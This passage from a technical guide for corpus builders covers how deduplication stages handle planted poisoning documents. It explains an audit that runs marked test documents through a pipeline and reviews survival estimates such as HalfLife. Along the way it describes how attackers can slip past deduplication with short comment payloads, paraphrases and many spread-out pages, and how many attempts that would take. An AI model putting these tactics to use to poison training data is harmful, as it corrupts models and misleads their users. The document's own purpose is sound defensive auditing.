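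An auditor could better separate the effects of training data and search by asking the same model the same questions with search turned off. Questions about claims that first appeared after the model's training data ended would test search alone. For a model with a public corpus, the auditor could also count the network's pages in the data before and after deduplication.

Because of this distinction, the Pravda network's copying is weak evidence that its operators are unaware of deduplication. A search needs to find only one page, and that page may be enough on a subject that nobody else covers. Publishing the same text on many national sites could be a sensible way to appear in searches in many countries, even if a training pipeline would discard most of the copies.

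### Reasons to keep copying

Some attackers don't need to vary their text. A short payload on other people's pages, such as a comment or the 10-character string in the watermark test, escapes most deduplication filters even when every copy is identical. Deduplication gives these attackers a reason to keep payloads short and spread them across many pages, and rewording matters only where a corpus builder counts short repeated passages.

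Repetition helps an attacker under other pipelines. With the *K2-V2* weights, for example, two copies of one text count for more than two texts that appear once each. An attacker who does not know which pipeline a builder uses might reasonably write many texts and post a few copies of each.

Varying the text also doesn't hide everything a campaign's documents have in common. *DSpin* detected articles reworded by spinning software, which replaces only words in its synonym dictionary. Zhang, Wang and Voelker obtained the dictionary and compared pages by the remaining words. They checked 198 pairs by hand and found no unrelated articles among the matches. Language models have no such dictionary, but a campaign against a company still has to name the company. Honest pages name it too, so the name alone doesn't distinguish them from the campaign's pages.

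The reworded spam had other features in common. Nearly three quarters of the campaigns on the wikis lasted less than a day, and almost every page contained a link. Campaigns with at least 100 pages linked to an average of about one domain for every six pages. The Insider reports that the Pravda sites also shared an IP address on a server in Russia, the same page structure and the same external links.

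A builder can look for such patterns only if the corpus keeps addresses, crawl dates and links after text extraction. Many false claims contain no link, and a language model can write in any style, so the only clues left may be a burst of new pages on one subject and the sites they come from. A product launch or an election can also cause such a burst, so an auditor would have to read a sample of the pages before deciding whether to remove them.

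## Testing a deduplication stage with planted documents

Most of the survival figures so far are calculated, but a real pipeline may contain a bug or an undocumented setting. Elazar and colleagues mention that their analysis of large corpora helped the makers of Dolma find bugs in the first version of its deduplication code. A builder can look for such problems by running harmless marked documents through an offline copy of the pipeline and counting how many survive.

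A cruder audit, which needs no planted documents, is to deduplicate the finished corpus again and measure how much is removed. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports how much MinHash would remove from several finished corpora when each is treated as a single shard. It would remove 85% of the paper's own DCLM-baseline, which had been deduplicated in 100 shards, and 36% of the non-empty documents in the first Dolma corpus, whose builders had removed only exact duplicates. It would remove almost nothing from the official release of RefinedWeb, another web corpus, which had apparently already been through MinHash as a single shard. Repeating the same search finds little, so if a second pass finds a lot, the first was too narrow or matched too strictly. The audit can't reveal paraphrases or planted comments, because MinHash misses those on the second pass too.

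### Planting the documents

The test uses five kinds of document, with 250 of each:

- identical copies of a 200-word article;
- lightly edited copies of such an article, each with a different two words changed;
- documents that share a 150-word template and differ in the other 50 words;
- paraphrases of one article, with every sentence reworded;
- genuine 500-word pages with the same 38-word passage inserted as a comment.

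The planted text can describe a lighthouse on a fictional island, whose name serves as the marker. The builder first checks that the name occurs nowhere in the corpus, and later searches for it to find the documents that survived. Each kind of document gets its own island. Serial numbers go in each document's record, next to its address and crawl date, because putting them in the text would give 250 otherwise identical copies different hashes and spoil the test.

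The test then runs as follows:

1. Choose web addresses at random from the raw crawl and take every capture of each one.
2. Add the test documents as saved web pages, before text extraction, with sites and crawl dates like those of real pages.
3. Add control documents, which are genuine pages of the same length and format.
4. Run every stage with the production settings and note after each one which documents remain.
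5. For each test document, record its duplicate cluster, the copy that the software kept, and the weight that copy received.
6. Count the kept documents of each kind to get the surviving count. Add up their weights and multiply by the number of training passes to get the exposure count.
7. Repeat the test with new texts and a new set of hash functions.

Sampling by address matters because a random sample of documents contains hardly any duplicates. If the crawler captured a page 40 times and the builder samples 1% of all documents, the chance of getting two or more captures is only 6%. The test copy should also have as many shards as the real pipeline. If the software treats clusters of 500 or more differently, the builder needs a family at least that large to trigger that rule.

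A test that starts from saved web pages, as Graf and colleagues' did, includes losses during extraction. To check that their simulation was realistic, they also posted comments to WordPress sites on their own machines and confirmed that the comments appeared in both the saved pages and the extracted text.

Controls show whether a stage reacts to the planted content or to something else. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that gives crawlers freshly generated text and code with deliberate errors. Only 13.0% of the text passed the paper's reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline, compared with 0.3% of real technical documentation of similar length. The low pass rate is therefore not evidence that the filters recognised the errors. Most Poison Fountain text is written as documentation, and a single rule about words without letters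 removed most of it and most of the real documentation.

Controls should come from the raw crawl, because pages from a finished corpus have already passed similar filters and are more likely to pass again. In the same experiment, 84.8% of documents from the released FineWeb corpus passed, compared with 8.7% of raw pages.

### Reading the counts

A builder should write down the expected counts before running the test. The table gives them for a pipeline that removes exact duplicates from the whole corpus, then runs MinHash with 14 bands of 8 and merges linked documents without checking pairs. These counts are based on one training pass, the *K2-V2* weights, and no losses in extraction or filtering.

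| Kind, 250 of each | Surviving count | Exposure count |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1 | 8 |
| Two words changed | 1 | 8 |
| 150-word template | about 63 | about 70 |
| Paraphrases | 250 | 250 |
| Passage in genuine pages | 250 | 250 |

The last exposure count assumes that the genuine pages had no other copies. If each page had one other copy, and the software kept the version with the passage, the count would be 750.

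Differences from these numbers help identify their cause. About 32 surviving identical copies would mean that the software searched 32 shards separately. About 95 would suggest that it searched each of 104 snapshots separately, if the builder spread the copies among them at random. If all 250 template documents survive, the software probably checks pairs before merging them. If about 89 survive, it may be using 26 bands of 11, which match this family less often.

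If none of 250 planted passages survive, the true survival rate could still be about 1.2%, because at that rate a test of this size would find no survivors one time in 20. An attacker with comments on 100,000 pages could then have about 1,200 of them in the corpus. Detecting rare survival requires a much larger test or separate measurements of each stage.

### The HalfLife estimate

Graf and colleagues measured the stages separately for the planted comments described earlier. They call their method HalfLife, and it multiplies three probabilities:

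P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(extraction keeps it | the page accepts it) × P(filters pass it | extraction keeps it)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate applies only to documents that passed the previous step. Their measurements give 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The last factor is the product of three pass rates. The format rules passed 28.8% of pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained.

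A builder can use this breakdown to see where the protection comes from. In this pipeline, the format rules removed the most, though they were not designed to detect planted text. The filtering depended mostly on the page around the comment. Pages with their original comments passed all the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant.

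The paper's introduction gives the overall probability as 0.15% rather than 0.13%, without explaining the difference. The difference has little effect on how many pages an attacker would have to try to get 250 documents into the corpus, which is about 167,000 at 0.15% and about 190,000 at 0.13%. For a different pipeline, either figure could be wrong by much more than the gap between them.

Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication filter, but it did not change how many of the planted comments survived. This is expected because each comment was on a different page and the sample held almost no other copies of those pages. Much looser settings would probably have made no difference either.

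A sample that includes every capture of each page could give a different result. Suppose the crawler captured a page 12 times, only the last five captures contain the comment, and the software matches all 12. The comment survives if the software keeps the newest capture, is lost if it keeps the earliest, and has a 42% chance of surviving if it keeps one at random.

HalfLife also assumes that each document's chance of survival is independent of the others, so that doubling the number of attempts doubles the number of survivors. That is reasonable for comments on unrelated pages, but not for copies of a whole article. If 250 identical copies leave one document, 500 copies also leave one. The multiplication therefore works up to the deduplication stage, and after that the builder has to plant whole families and count them:

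exposure count = documents that reach deduplication × share that deduplication keeps × average weight × training passes

The share in this formula has to come from a test with a family of the same kind and about the same size.

One offline test has been checked, on a small scale, against a released corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran archived pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, through their copy of the FineWeb pipeline, and 3.0% survived. They then searched the parts of the released FineWeb corpus that came from two snapshots, in which the crawler had captured a total of 36 pages of the maze. At the offline rate, about one page should have survived, and they found one. A single page is weak evidence, but it is consistent with that rate.

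### Which method catches which kind

The next table lists each kind of test against the four matching methods. "Measured" means someone planted or captured such material and counted the result, sometimes in a setting very different from a web corpus. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the method works.

| Kind | Exact hashing | MinHash | Repeated-passage removal | Semantic matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
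| Identical copies | Leaves one (measured) | Leaves one (inferred) | Leaves one or none (inferred) | Leaves one (inferred) |
| Lightly edited copies | Misses them (measured) | Catches many (measured) | Cuts long unchanged runs (inferred) | Probably catches them (inferred) |
| Shared template | Misses it (inferred) | Depends on the check of pairs (inferred) | Cuts the template, leaves the rest (inferred) | Depends on the varied text (inferred) |
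| Paraphrases | Misses them (inferred) | Misses them (measured) | Misses them (measured) | Probably catches some (inferred) |
| Short passages in genuine pages | Misses them (inferred) | Misses them (measured) | Catches some, depending on length (measured) | Misses them (inferred) |

The two measured entries for exact hashing come from the *Poisoned-MRAG* experiment, which used images in a search database. The entry for lightly edited copies under MinHash comes from Huang's small test, in which the software found 54% of the duplicates. The entries for paraphrases come from the documents about the invented Argentine dish, which were written separately and so varied more than paraphrases of one article. In both that study and the comment experiment, document matching missed short passages.

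No entry for semantic matching or shared templates is a measurement. Builders would learn the most by testing these themselves, particularly semantic matching on paraphrases, which the other methods miss.

A blogger built a maze of web pages to trap crawlers, and Common Crawl captured 179 of the pages in six months. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found only 55 distinct texts among them, because the maze serves a small pool of pages under many addresses. When they ran these texts through the FineWeb pipeline, 38 of the 55 (69.1%) survived, and near-duplicate removal was the only stage that rejected any. Deduplication therefore reduced the 179 captures to 38 documents.

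Some pipelines use only some of the methods in the table. *LSHBloom* (2024), which describes a memory-saving alternative to standard MinHash software, notes that the older CCNet pipeline converts text to lower case and then identifies only identical documents. For such a pipeline, only the first column applies, and four of the five kinds of planted document should pass through untouched.

Each kind that survives points to a different setting:

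- If identical copies survive, the builder should widen the search.
- If edited copies survive, the builder can loosen the MinHash match or normalise more of the text.
- If templates survive, the choice is whether to check pairs before merging them.
- If short passages survive, the builder can extract comments separately and use a shorter minimum length for them.
- If paraphrases survive, lowering the semantic threshold until they disappear may cost too many genuine documents. Listing groups of similar documents for someone to read is safer than deleting them.

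The controls show how many genuine documents each change removes. For example, some genuine property listings share 150 words of legal text and differ in 50. With 14 bands of 8 and no check of pairs, the software removes about 75% of the planted template documents and about 75% of these listings. With 26 bands of 11, it removes about 64% of each. MinHash compares only words, so no choice of bands can separate the two groups. Information from outside the text, such as the site or the crawl date, might separate them.

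### Duplicate clusters as a warning

Deduplication software lists which texts repeat, and where, before it deletes anything. An auditor can search this list for clusters that are much larger than in the previous snapshot, or whose copies appear mostly on sites new to the crawler. Groups of documents that fall just short of the matching threshold also deserve attention.

Cluster size alone is a weak sign of poisoning, because the largest clusters are nearly always benign. Elazar and colleagues listed the most repeated texts in several older corpora. In OSCAR, a web corpus, the most common was a notice telling forum visitors to register before logging in, with 1.8 million copies. In RedPajama, it was a form for citing plant names, with about 214,000 copies. In LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, about a million captions consisted of the words "Front Cover". A poisoning campaign with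 250 copies would form a far smaller cluster than any of these.

There are also too many clusters to read. The Pile contained 64.6 million groups of identical documents, with an average of about two copies each. An alarm that wrongly flagged only one group in 10,000 would still give an auditor about 6,500 false alarms to check.

Sites and dates help narrow the list. Suppose two clusters each have 300 copies on 300 sites. One is a software licence whose copies appeared gradually over ten years. The other is an article about a company, and its copies all appeared within a week, 280 of them on sites new to the crawl. The second is more suspicious, but a press release sent to new local news sites could look much the same, so someone still has to read the article.

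Finding near misses requires a log of rejected pairs, which most software probably doesn't keep. For example, in the family of 250 documents with a 150-word template, a pipeline that checks pairs and uses 14 bands of 8 would compare about 6,000 pairs and reject them all, because their similarity is 0.59. A log of these rejections would contain about 188 of the documents, rejected against one another thousands of times, even though none was in a duplicate cluster. The other 62 or so would not appear, because they share no bucket with any other document.

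An auditor could also plot how many document pairs have each similarity score. Elazar and colleagues did something similar with document lengths, where they expected a smooth curve. Some exact lengths were much more common than their neighbours, which led them to pages in C4 generated from templates, such as phone-directory entries that differed only in the number. A spike just below the matching threshold might similarly reveal documents that someone had edited until they no longer matched. It could just as well come from an ordinary template, so the auditor would still need to check the documents.

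A deduplication stage would not find a campaign whose documents have nothing in common. Common Crawl captured 14 pages from Poison Fountain, all different, because the service generates new text for every request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses and looked for strings that would identify its output elsewhere. Every error they had confirmed by hand occurred only once. The strings that recurred were genuine, such as licence text and the names of real software functions. They could trace the captured pages only because people had posted the service's address on Reddit and Common Crawl records the address of every page.

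### Keeping what deduplication removed

When deduplication removes copies of planted documents, it also removes most of the evidence about the poisoning campaign. An auditor who later learns that one document was planted can use the removed copies to find out which other sites carried it and when it first appeared.

A record of each removed document's address, crawl date, hash and cluster number takes about 130 bytes. *Olmo 3* removed about 29 billion web documents, so these records would take about 3.8 trillion bytes, roughly a tenth of the size of the text it kept. Storing the removed text as well would take much more space. A builder could store the text only for clusters whose copies differ, since an identical copy adds nothing to the text that stays.

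*L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) describes a small language model trained on one graphics processor, with deduplication as a check that the data had to pass before training. The log lists 3,312,229 documents indexed, 52,995,632 MinHash bands, and 205,560 repeated segments removed. Outsiders can do some checking with these totals. The number of bands is exactly 16 times 3,312,227, which is two fewer than the number of documents indexed. This suggests that each document had 16 bands, except for two that never got a signature, perhaps because they were too short.

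An outsider would need the cluster records, not just the totals, to determine whether a particular planted family survived or which copy the software kept. Li also did not train a model without the filters, and so does not attribute a benchmark gain to any of them.

### How the test can mislead

A common problem is that the pipeline changes after the test. A builder may deduplicate the corpus, improve the text extraction software, and never run deduplication again, even though pages that used to differ in their menus may now be identical. The sign of this problem is that a full run reduces a new batch of identical test copies, added before extraction, to one document, but a second MinHash pass over the finished corpus still finds many duplicates.

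The choice of extraction software can greatly change the result. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues passed pages from Iocaine, another crawler trap, through three extraction methods. One left a median of 0 characters per page and another left 1,277. With the first, most of the pages are empty, and exact hashing treats the empty pages as duplicates. A builder could mistake this extraction failure for successful deduplication, so the test records losses after every stage.

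According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection regularly reruns deduplication as new data arrives, so the process must be fast. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated before filtering, which avoids rerunning deduplication when the filters change, but not when the extraction changes.

A builder who chooses thresholds only by benchmark scores will also not notice if the surviving count of a planted family rises from 1 to 50. Scores may be higher when some near-duplicates are left in place, which many pipelines do on purpose, according to Nijkamp and colleagues. The builder can see the rise only by recording the planted counts next to the scores for every setting.

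A builder who discards the cluster records may not notice the problem until an investigation. Searching for the marker still shows how many planted documents survived, but nobody can tell whether a missing document was removed by a filter or as a duplicate, or which copy was kept in its place. A builder can check for this before release by picking a planted document that did not survive and trying to explain, using only the records, why it was removed.

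Reusing the same test batch makes a pipeline look better than it is. Some software keeps an index of hashes to compare new data with old. If the index still holds the previous test, even the first of 250 identical copies matches an entry, and the software removes them all. Finding no surviving copies when the builder expected one is therefore a warning. Thresholds tuned until an old batch disappeared may also miss a new one, so the builder should write fresh texts for each test and compare the results.

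Test documents can leak into the real corpus. Even if their content is harmless, a few hundred pages about an imaginary lighthouse could teach a model that it exists. Before training starts, the builder should search the final data, including any rewritten text, for every island name used in the test documents.
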